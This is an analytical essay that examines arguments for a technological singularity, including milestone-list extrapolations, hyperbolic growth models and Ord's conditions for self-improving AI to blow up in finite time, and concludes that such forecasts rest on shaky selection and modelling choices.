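# From Ever-Faster Events to Inevitable Outcomes: Judging an Argument for the Technological Singularity

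## The argument and its three steps

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history when technology changes too fast for people to predict or control what comes next. Most accounts tie it to artificial intelligence (AI), on the reasoning that a machine able to design better machines would speed up progress, which would in turn produce even better machines. Another argument for expecting a singularity starts from the claim that events of some kind, such as inventions, arrive at ever shorter intervals. If this trend continues, their rate will soon exceed any bound, and people conclude from this that the events will reach everyone.

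On 1 April 2025 Richard Korzekwa, who has also written for the research project AI Impacts, applied that reasoning to car crashes in *You will crash your car in front of my house within the next week*. LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, lists the post among its April Fool's jokes. Korzekwa had lived in the house for 15 months. Two cars had crashed outside it several months apart, and a third crashed a few weeks after the second. He extended the trend and predicted a "car crash singularity" in the early hours of Monday 7 April, as the frequency of crashes approached infinity. A commenter who read the dates off his graph put the intervals at about 155 and 27 days. The commenter objected to the straight-line extrapolation and fitted a curve instead, but also got 7 April. Korzekwa argued that every car would have to crash at least once, because a few cars couldn't account for all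 the crashes if each can survive only finitely many before it stops moving.

The joke works because each sentence seems to follow from the one before. Call a crash an event and a car an object, and the reasoning has three steps, which would serve equally well for inventions and firms, or for AI models and people:

1. The intervals between events are shrinking, so the event rate will grow without bound as some finite date approaches.
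2. A rate without bound supplies as many events as the argument could require.
3. Each object has a finite capacity, meaning a largest number of events it can take part in before it wears out. The events must therefore spread until they have reached every object.

Each step can fail on its own. Shrinking intervals need not produce infinitely many events by a fixed date. Gaps of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on keep getting shorter, but their sum eventually exceeds any number of years. A high rate also need not produce many events if it lasts only a very short time. Suppose crashes come at a rate of 1/√(1 − t) per year, where t is the time in years, starting from 0. The rate grows without bound as t approaches 1, but the expected total by then is only two crashes.

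The step from many events to every object is partly arithmetic. The commenter put the number of cars in the world at 1.47 billion. If three crashes wreck a car for good, 4.41 billion crashes would wreck every car. But crashes on one street can only happen to cars that drive down it. Once those cars are wrecked, the crashes stop, well short of 4.41 billion, and a car on another continent is untouched. The arithmetic gives no reason to think that 4.41 billion crashes will happen.

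### Rates, counts and three kinds of growth

Three quantities are easy to confuse in arguments like this. The interval is the time between one event and the next, the event rate is the number of events per unit of time at a given moment, and the cumulative count is the total so far. An interval of 155 days corresponds to a rate of about 2.4 crashes a year, and an interval of 27 days to about 13.5. So the estimated rate rose almost sixfold between Korzekwa's second and third crashes, while the cumulative count went from two to three.

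How a rate or a count goes on from there depends on the kind of growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their successors, starts from the equation economists commonly use:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the growing quantity, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, k is a constant that sets the pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly the size of A affects its growth. When r equals 1, growth is exponential, so A rises by a constant percentage per unit of time and is finite at every date. When r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles its speed. The percentage rate then rises with size, and A follows a hyperbola that climbs to infinity at a finite date, called a finite-time singularity. Economists call the case of r above 1 increasing returns, and Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological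 singularity*, concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

The equation for logistic growth subtracts a second term from the exponential one, giving dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is a ceiling. While A is far below K, the subtracted term hardly matters and the curve looks exponential. As A nears K, the two terms come closer to cancelling and growth slows toward zero, which gives the curve its S-shape.

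*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives formulas for exponential growth, 2^t, and hyperbolic growth, 1/(1 − t), which solves Ord's equation with r = 2 and k = 1. The table compares these with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 10 and would otherwise double every year, like 2^t. All three start at 1.

| Time t, in years | Exponential: 2^t | Hyperbolic: 1/(1 − t) | Logistic: 10/(1 + 9 × 2^−t) |
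|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 10 | 1.72 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 2.00 | infinite | 1.82 |
| 10 | 1,024 | no meaning | 9.91 |

After a tenth of a year, the curves are within 5% of one another, too close to tell apart from a handful of data points. By the end of the first year, the hyperbolic curve has gone to infinity, while the exponential and logistic curves are still close to each other and no higher than 2. By year 10, the exponential has reached 1,024 and the logistic 9.91. After t = 1, the hyperbolic formula gives negative values (−0.11 at year 10), which are meaningless here because the number of crashes per year can't be negative.

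The table also shows that a rate can grow much faster than a count. If the hyperbolic column represents crashes per year, the rate reaches 100 a year at t = 0.99, but the expected number of crashes since the start (the area under the curve) is only about 4.6. That total goes to infinity at t = 1, but almost all of it arrives in the last instant, where one would least trust the formula.

### What "singularity" has meant

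The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir by von Neumann's friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster, as if toward "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words. It comes just after a remark about a different worry, that people might one day lose interest in science. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles on no value, finite or infinite, which makes it different from a point where the function simply goes to infinity. It is unclear whether Ulam had this technical meaning in mind.

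I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The passage describes a feedback loop but gives no curve or rate. Whether the loop keeps accelerating or stalls depends on how much each machine improves on the last and how long each round takes.

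The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge made "the Singularity" a common term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, in networks, in people closely linked to machines or through biology. Progress would then continue on ever shorter time scales, and people would have to discard their present models of the world. Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress, and held that there would be no true Singularity without superhuman intelligence.

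Vinge had already told a story close to Korzekwa's in a novel. In *The Singularity*, Brand (1999) summarizes the plot. Characters cut off from the flow of time return to find the Earth empty. They work out from the records that innovations which once took years had come to take months and then days, before the records stop. The reason everybody has gone remains a mystery in the novel, and it is not deduced from the shrinking intervals that led up to the disappearance.

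In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of an evolutionary process, including technology, supplies the tools for the next. As a result, he claimed, the rate of progress grows exponentially, roughly doubling every decade. He described the Singularity as change so rapid and profound that it amounts to a "rupture in the fabric of human history", but he also wrote that, mathematically, there is no rupture and growth rates stay finite.

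Kurzweil's figures make that qualification easy to miss. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, measures progress in units of twenty years at the pace of the year 2000. The world would complete one such unit in 14 years, by 2014, and the next in seven. Under Kurzweil's premise that the pace doubles every ten years, successive units take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals keep shrinking, but by smaller and smaller proportions, and their total grows without limit, so there is no date at which progress becomes infinite. A reader who instead kept halving the intervals (14, 7, 3.5 and so on) would get a total of 28 years and wrongly conclude that progress becomes infinite by 2028.

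The word "singularity" has two senses. In the mathematical sense, a formula has a singularity at a value of t where it stops giving a finite number. In the historical sense, a singularity is a change in human affairs too fast or too strange for people to foresee or steer. Walsh calls it a quibble that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, since many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. But for an argument like Korzekwa's, the distinction determines whether the singularity has a date at all. Walsh adds that even whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale, because a quantity that grows exponentially on one scale grows in a straight line on a logarithmic one.

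Ord uses "singularity" strictly in the mathematical sense and is not sure that anyone who works on such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers usually take the infinite value as a sign that some factor they left out must take over before the model reaches it. A hyperbola may still describe the earlier period better than an exponential does, just as an exponential often describes the start of an S-curve.

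Sources disagree even about the origin of the metaphor. Ord treats it as a borrowing from mathematics. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) traces it to black holes, which have a boundary that no outside observer can see past, and Brand does too. The black hole seems to fit Vinge's usage better, because his usage concerns a limit on prediction and not the size of any number. Ulam and von Neumann were mathematicians, and the older remark could have either origin.

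The historical sense covers several claims, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil's school holds that change follows smooth curves, so people can forecast when new technologies will arrive. Vinge's holds that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do. Good's holds that intelligence that improves itself will increase rapidly, though not necessarily along a smooth curve. These views support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a person who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 is predicting what Vinge thought unpredictable, and assuming that smarter designers would not change the trend.

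In 2026 several technology executives said that the singularity had already begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity". He meant that AI had become able to improve itself, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Stripe's new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year, and the number of firms incorporating through its service had more than doubled. These increases are steep but finite, so people can live through this kind of singularity and carry on with ordinary business, which nobody could do after Korzekwa's 7 April.

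Only the mathematical sense of "singularity" gives Korzekwa's argument an unlimited supply of events by a fixed date. Vinge described an exponential runaway and Kurzweil described finite rates, so neither account provides such a date. An exponential process could still reach everyone, because the number of cars or people is finite and an exponential count eventually passes any finite number. Crashes that start at one a year and double in frequency every year would total 1.47 billion after about 30 years. Whether they could include every car would depend on whether the doubling could last three decades on one street, and on which cars kept driving there.

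## Choosing and dating the events

Korzekwa's three crashes were all events of one kind, and each had a date. Arguments about the technological singularity often start from a looser list of "milestones" in the history of life and technology, and the compiler has to decide which events were important enough to include. If the compiler knows recent events better than old ones, the intervals between listed events will shrink even if nothing has sped up.

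The best-known example is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The horizontal axis gives the age of each milestone, and the vertical axis gives the time until the next one. In one version both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples (10 years, 100 years, 1,000 years). The milestones then lie close to a straight line, which runs from intervals of billions of years early in the history of life to decades in the age of the computer.

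### Where Kurzweil's milestones came from

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis supplied much of the data, though he rejects Kurzweil's conclusions. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) wrote that all the data for the charts in its first chapter came from two of his own articles. He had collected fourteen sets of milestones and openly acknowledged their faults. One set came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve had heavily biased both of these sets. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth set, an average of thirteen of the others, and counted all fifteen as independent sources.

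The way Modis combined the sets matters more than any single date. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that the sets held 302 entries in total. He sorted these into time buckets that grow wider with age and made each cluster of entries into one "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28. One milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion (when most of the main animal groups appeared) with the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, although these developments span more than 200 million years. The transistor and the Internet are less than half a century apart but belong to separate milestones. Sorting events this way tends to produce long intervals followed by short ones, so it may account for some of the acceleration in the final list.

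Modis used the list to make a forecast. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Halving an interval therefore doubles the estimated change. Modis never measured change separately, so any bias in the dates also biases his estimates of change.

Modis then fitted two curves to the change per milestone. The exponential curve predicted the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. This curve can reach infinity by a particular date because it is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. The logistic curve predicted the next milestone in 2033 and the following one in 2078. Modis preferred the logistic curve because it fitted slightly better and because, by 2012, he could see no obvious candidate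 for the milestone the exponential curve had predicted for 2009. He concluded that the rate of change had peaked in the 1990s and would soon decline.

His later work shows how much the results depend on the compiler's choices. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) drew up a new list of 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT suggested and he then checked and edited. He reduced these to 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire, which he now dated to 700,000 years ago instead of 325,000. The last was the emergence of AI in 2023, ten years earlier than his previous logistic forecast. He expects the next between 2050 and 2052. Modis still finds that complexity is close to its peak, but he now puts the peak in the 2020s instead of the 1990s.

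### Panov, Snooks and Korotayev

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a similar list at almost the same time as Modis. His list has 20 events, from the origin of life about 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Panov looked for a constant factor by which the intervals between events shrink. Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, gives Panov's factor as 2.67 and the date of convergence as 2004.

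The most thorough comparison of the two lists is by Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. He converted the intervals to event rates and looked for the curve that fitted best. For the 27 milestones that Kurzweil took from Modis, he found

event rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year and the rate is in milestones per year. For Panov's list the top number is 1.886 and the date is 2027. Both curves are hyperbolic and account for about 99.9% of the variation in the rates. On the first formula, the typical interval was about 1,000 years around the year 29 and about 100 years around 1829.

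Korotayev had doubted both lists because of how Modis and Panov chose and dated events. He changed his mind because the lists agree even though they had no source in common. Their milestones also differ. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten and Panov has seven, and few of them match closely. Korotayev therefore thinks the acceleration is real, but he doesn't expect infinite progress in 2029. He takes the date as a sign that the acceleration must give way to a slowdown, which he believes began some decades ago.

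The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A hyperbola of this form means only that each interval is roughly proportional to the time left before the final date. If that date is close to the present, each interval is also roughly proportional to the age of the milestone that begins it. In the list that Kurzweil used, every interval is between 34% and 90% of that age. Two compilers working independently around 2002 would produce the same pattern and nearly the same final date if both gave less attention to the past in proportion to its distance. Lists compiled in different centuries would be a better test than lists compiled independently at about the same time.

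The dates also depend on the method. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) refitted both lists and got about 2058 for Modis's and 2016 for Panov's, with margins of roughly 18 and 3 years. They warn that the result depends strongly on where the data end. It also depends on the year from which the ages are counted back. Modis's list counts back from 2000, but they counted the same ages back from 2020, which moved the Internet from 1995 to 2015 and made every other milestone 20 years later too. With the ages counted from 2000, their fit gives about 2038.

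Graeme Snooks, an Australian economist and historian, is often cited with Panov and Kurzweil as a third independent source for the date of the singularity. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) reports that Australian, Russian and American researchers separately calculated a turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev disputes this, saying that Snooks did not try to calculate a singularity date, Kurzweil never formally extended the curve, and Panov's result was 2004.

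### Schmidhuber's doubt

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a pattern like this in his own field and then questioned it. His list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* starts with the first mechanical calculator in 1623. Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer came about two centuries later, and the theory of computation and the first working program-controlled machines came about a century after that. The World Wide Web followed half a century later, in 1990. If the intervals keep halving, the next breakthrough falls in 2015 and the series converges around 2040. Schmidhuber put this "Omega point" between 2030 and 2040.

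The halving depends on which events Schmidhuber left out. He treats the move from relays to tubes to transistors as predictable progress without earth-shaking events, while Modis counts the transistor as part of a milestone. Adding the transistor, invented in 1947, changes the intervals from roughly 210, 100 and 55 years to roughly 210, 100, 10 and 45 years, which no longer halve.

Schmidhuber also extended the pattern over 40,000 years of human history, placing each major event half as many lifetimes before Omega as the previous one. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he puts writing and the first high civilizations at 64 lifetimes before Omega and the invention of printing in China at 16. He allows each date an error of about 10%. With lifetimes of 80 years, 10% of 64 lifetimes is about 500 years, so any important event within a window of about a thousand years would fit.

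He then suggests that the pattern may come from memory. People's memories and societies' history books may give equal space to periods that grow exponentially longer toward the past. A history book might have one chapter on the last 10 years, one on the 90 years before that and one on the 900 before those. If each chapter covers one great event, the events will seem to come ten times faster from one chapter to the next, right up to the year of publication. Schmidhuber thinks this might explain why there have always been plenty of prophets who believe the end is near.

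Modis raises the same possibility in an afterthought to his paper. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. He concedes that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern in his milestones.

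| List | Events | Average factor by which intervals shrink | Date of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, as used by Kurzweil | 27 | about 2.1 | 2029 (Korotayev); 2058 (Bellina and colleagues) |
| Panov | 20 | 2.67 | 2004 (Panov); 2027 (Korotayev); 2016 (Bellina and colleagues) |
| Schmidhuber, computing only | 4 | about 2 | 2030 to 2040 (Schmidhuber) |

The 2.1 in the first row follows from Korotayev's date. The time left before 2029 falls in 26 steps from 10 billion years at the first milestone to 34 years at the last.

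### A recipe that converges on the present

A list of milestones can produce a singularity even if it contains no information about the world. Suppose someone compiling a list picks one milestone from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The table gives the dates for a list compiled in 2026 and for one compiled in 1900.

| Age of milestone, in years | Interval to the next, in years | Date if compiled in 2026 | Date if compiled in 1900 |
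|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 7975 BC | 8101 BC |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1026 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 | 1926 | 1800 |
| 10 | 9, if the pattern continues | 2016 | 1890 |

Each interval is 0.9 times the age of the milestone that begins it. On logarithmic axes, multiplying by 0.9 moves every point down by the same distance, so the points form a straight line. If the pattern continues after the last milestone, the next intervals are 9 years, 0.9 years, 0.09 years and so on. These add up to exactly 10 years, so the first compiler arrives at 2026 and the second at 1900.

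The compiler of 1900 could easily have found events to fit. Farming, the earliest dated printed book (868), Volta's battery (1800) and the motor car (1886) come close enough, and all are real and important. The recipe only determines how many events the compiler takes from each period.

Kevin Drum, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly* who accepted most of Kurzweil's case, found this problem in Kurzweil's chart almost at once. He noticed that the milestones stopped about 30 years before the book came out. When he extended the line to the month before he wrote, he found that great inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. He wrote that the singularity should therefore be imminent, not 40 years away.

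Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that any such chart points to "now", no matter when someone draws it. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer.

Kelly is right that the horizontal axis leads to the present and can't go past it, because an age of zero has no place on a logarithmic scale. But he goes too far when he says that any log-log graph will show a singularity there. Events spaced exactly 100 years apart would give a flat line. The sloping line appears only when intervals are proportional to age, which could happen because the compiler remembers recent events better or because events really did speed up. His Franklin example amounts to a prediction about what a list made in 1800 would look like. Under Korotayev's formula, the typical interval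 in 1800 was about 110 years, so an accurate chart made that year should flatten out at intervals of around a century. If a chart made then ran straight down to intervals of a few years instead, that would be strong evidence for Kelly's view.

Kurzweil replied to Drum by email, "It isn't valid to extend a log-log plot." He said the chart was meant only to show that a process had accelerated in the past. To make a forecast, one should plot the trend against ordinary time and check that it won't run into a limit. He repeated that an exponential trend never reaches a mathematical singularity.

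This reply disposes of the one-week interval, but it leaves Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 dependent on other evidence, chiefly the growth of computing power. It is less successful as a defence of the chart. A chart called "Countdown to Singularity" invites readers to extend it. Plotting the milestones against ordinary time also doesn't produce Kurzweil's exponential. Korotayev found that an exponential accounts for only 28% of the variation in their rates, compared with 99.9% for the hyperbola that ends in 2029. Most importantly, the reply rests on the assumption that the chart shows acceleration in the past, but the way people choose milestones could produce the same line.

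Some of the acceleration is surely real. About 10,000 years separate the first farms from the steam engine, and about 200 separate the steam engine from the Moon landing. It is hard to imagine a sensible list of events that would reverse this pattern. But the milestone charts don't provide a reliable measure of the acceleration, which is necessary for calculating a date of convergence.

### Checking a list of events

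The first safeguard is to define what counts as an event before counting any, using a rule that ignores dates. Without such a rule, people can find whichever trend they expect. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) compared his own lifetime with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and lived to see the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen far less. One reader answered with a long list of changes since about 1957, from pocket calculators to sonograms. Nordmann's comparison suggests a slowdown and the reader's list the opposite, but neither had stated in advance what would count.

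It also helps to see how the list would have looked at an earlier date, ideally by using lists that people made at the time, such as the chronologies in old encyclopedias. At least one early calculation is available for comparison. According to Korotayev, in 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated that a singularity would come in 1921 by one version of his method and in 2025 by another.

A quicker test is to cut off a modern list at an earlier date, though the list still reflects its modern compiler's choices. The last five milestones in Kurzweil's version of Modis's list fall in about 1461, 1775, 1900, 1950 and 1995. If the list stops at 1900 and the intervals keep shrinking by the ratio between the last two, they converge in 1983. Stopping at 1950 also gives 1983. With 1995 included, the last two intervals are 50 and 45 years, and the same calculation gives 2400. A date that moves by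 four centuries when one milestone is added can't support a forecast for this decade. This instability doesn't show in Korotayev's fit because the fit covers billions of years and the last few points have little influence on it.

The last check is to separate how often something happens from how often it is recorded. The two are especially easy to confuse when counting AI incidents, meaning cases in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen every year, and that the share reaching a public database rises from 5% to 10%, 20% and then 40% as journalists take more interest. The database will contain 50, 100, 200 and 400 incidents for those years, doubling each year while the true number stays the same. If volunteers later add missed cases but find mostly recent ones, the curve will be steeper still.

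One remedy is to count something hard to miss. Modis, writing about car accidents in the United States, used deaths because people define and record them more consistently than lesser accidents. He also divided by population, since a larger population has more accidents even if each person's risk stays the same. For AI, this would mean counting the most serious harms separately and dividing by some measure of use. It would also mean dating each incident by when it happened rather than when someone reported it.

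Counts of AI model releases have less of a reporting problem, because companies announce their products, but what counts as a release can change over time. A developer that used to release one model a year might now offer three sizes and update each every quarter. That makes 12 releases a year if every version counts and one if only new generations do. Either rule can be reasonable, as long as the person counting applies it to both early and recent years.

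## When ever-shorter intervals add up to infinitely many events

Even if a list of events passes these checks and the intervals really are shrinking toward zero, infinitely many events fit into a finite time only if the intervals shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the first interval lasts a year and each later one is half as long as the one before, the sum approaches two years but never exceeds it, because each interval takes up half of the remaining time. The earlier series of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on has no finite sum. Its third and fourth intervals together last more than half a year, and so do the next four, the next eight, and every later group that doubles in size this way.

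| Intervals completed | Total time if each is half the last, in years | Total time if the nth lasts 1/n years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 5.19 |
| 1.47 billion | 2.00 | 21.7 |

Both sequences start with intervals of a year and half a year, so someone who has seen only three events can't tell them apart. The last row uses the number of cars in the world, 1.47 billion. The 1/n sequence never produces infinitely many events in a finite time, but it reaches that number in under 22 years because its cumulative count grows exponentially.

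A small change in how quickly the intervals shrink can also determine whether their sum is finite. If the nth interval lasts 1/n years, the sum is infinite, but if it lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the sum is about 100.6 years. After 1.47 billion intervals, the two totals are still close, at 21.7 and 19.6 years respectively.

### Solomonoff's self-accelerating computers

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built an early model in which intervals shrink fast enough for infinitely many events to fit into a finite time. In Ord's simplified version, suppose computing speeds double every two years and AI systems take over the research behind the doubling. Once their computers are twice as fast, they do the same research in half the time, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... adds up to four years, by which time computing speed would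 be infinite.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used differential equations instead of a series. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and equivalent machines, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Spending at a rate R adds machines to the community, and the community improves the machines:

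dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The constant a is 0.1733, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years as long as c stays at 1. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. For large c the squared term dominates, so growth is hyperbolic. With any positive level of spending, c reaches infinity at a finite date, and the level affects only how long this takes. If one year's budget buys machines equal to the whole human community at starting prices (R = 1), c reaches infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes between 21 and 22.

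Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point, and that the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. That had depended on new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and nobody could be sure of the next ones. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. His equation puts tenfold growth about 14 months before the infinite date and hundredfold growth about six weeks before it. Most of the growth he considered realistic therefore falls close to the infinite date, where his warning about the equations applies most.

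### The condition for continuous growth

The equation dA/dt = kA^r, common in economics, has a singularity whenever r is greater than 1. Ord asks whether all growth faster than exponential has one, and replaces the power of A with any function f:

dA/dt = f(A)

If A grows at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting value A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

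t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If f stays positive and this integral is finite, A has a singularity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The integral adds up the time taken for each small gain in A, just as the discrete sum adds up the time between events.

For f(A) = A², the integral from 10 to infinity is 1/10, so A becomes infinite after a tenth of a time unit. For f(A) = A, the integral is infinite and growth is exponential. The function f(A) = A log A (with natural logarithms) grows faster than A and slower than A², and the integral is still infinite. The table shows how long A takes to reach the square of its current value under each law.

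| Growth law | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 10,000 | From 10,000 to 100 million | From 10 to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = A | 2.30 | 4.61 | 9.21 | infinite |
| dA/dt = A log A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | infinite |
| dA/dt = A² | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

Under exponential growth, A doubles in a constant time. If A instead increases at a rate of A log A, it squares in a constant time, which is far faster once A is large. The solution, A₀ raised to the power e^t, is a double exponential and is finite at every date. So a rising growth rate doesn't show that a singularity is coming. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, the quantity outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite.

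The roboticist Hans Moravec found this boundary before Ord did. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled computers that add to the knowledge used to build computers. To his surprise, the singularity appeared somewhere between growth proportional to knowledge and growth proportional to its square. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then worked out where it begins. Starting from 1, an exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1, an exponent of 1.1 gives one at time 10 and an exponent of 1.01 gives one at time 100. The singularity comes later as the exponent falls toward 1, but it still occurs for any exponent above 1. A growth rate of A(1 + log A) gives a double exponential with no singularity, and squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back.

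Kurzweil, who expected growth rates to stay finite, preferred the version without a singularity. Ord reports that Kurzweil defended A log A in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, arguing that a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil derives the logarithm from a network effect. He argues that a network of n users is worth about log n to each of them, and so n log n in total. He rejects Bob Metcalfe's formula, which makes the value proportional to n², because he says that if the Internet doubled in size, it would be worth more to him but not twice as much.

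That judgement matters because if knowledge grew at a rate proportional to its square, as Metcalfe's formula would suggest, the same model would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil also says that computing data fit a double exponential, but that fit can't rule out a hyperbola, because the two curves may not have diverged noticeably yet.

Ord has a similar reason for taking A log A seriously. If A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work, total progress is proportional to A log A. He admits that the range of functions between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that small changes in the returns to research could push a process out of it. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time improvements take.

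### Feedback loops that take time

In a differential equation, each gain immediately starts to speed up further gains. AI development works in rounds, because developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own sound from a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps at that interval.

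Under the law dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, A becomes infinite after one year in continuous time. If A instead rises by A² only at the end of each year, its values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A has only doubled after one year, when the continuous version becomes infinite, and it exceeds three million after five years. It grows as a double exponential but is finite at the end of every year. This holds for any choice of f, because by any given year the process has completed finitely many rounds, each adding a finite amount.

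The length of a round can change, however. Ord calls the length of the nth round the generation time Tₙ, and the improvement made in that round ΔAₙ. His theorem gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a singularity:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... have a finite sum.
- The improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... add up to more than any finite number.

Ord's Zeno condition is that the generation times have a finite sum, and his boundlessness condition is that the improvements add up to infinity. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many rounds take place before any given date, and finitely many finite improvements can't add up to infinity. If the boundlessness condition fails, A stays below a ceiling however many rounds take place. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds take place before a finite date, and A grows past every finite level.

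A process that easily meets one condition still has no singularity if it fails the other. Ord imagines a process whose nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast but has no singularity, because infinitely many rounds would take infinite time. A second process, whose nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, does have a singularity, although it doesn't look explosive for a long time. A gains about 10 in the first ten years and about 69 in the first fifty, then passes every finite number before year 101.

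If there are infinitely many crashes, their cumulative count grows without bound, because each crash adds one. For AI, whether A grows without bound depends on what it measures. Suppose successive systems fail on one task in 10, then one in 100, then one in 1,000, and so on. The average number of tasks per failure grows without bound, but the success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and can't exceed 100%. Ord points out that the number of tasks per failure could actually become infinite, which would only mean that the system had become perfectly reliable at those tasks.

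Doubling times can also mislead, because they can keep halving without leading to a singularity. Suppose A is squared once a year, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and six weeks. These times form the halving series, which adds up to two years, but the process has already run for four because each doubling time lasts for a whole year. Whether there is a singularity depends on the generation time, which is a year throughout.

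### What a minimum generation time does

A minimum generation time rules out a singularity. If no round can take less than a month, at most 12 rounds fit into a year and at most 1,200 into a century. This is true even if many projects run in parallel. If each project takes at least a month and can start at most ten others, the number of projects after a year may be enormous, but it is finite.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a different model, in which improvements affect the pace of research only after a fixed delay. Any delay greater than zero prevents the infinity. Capability then approaches a double exponential, whose speed depends on the length of the delay.

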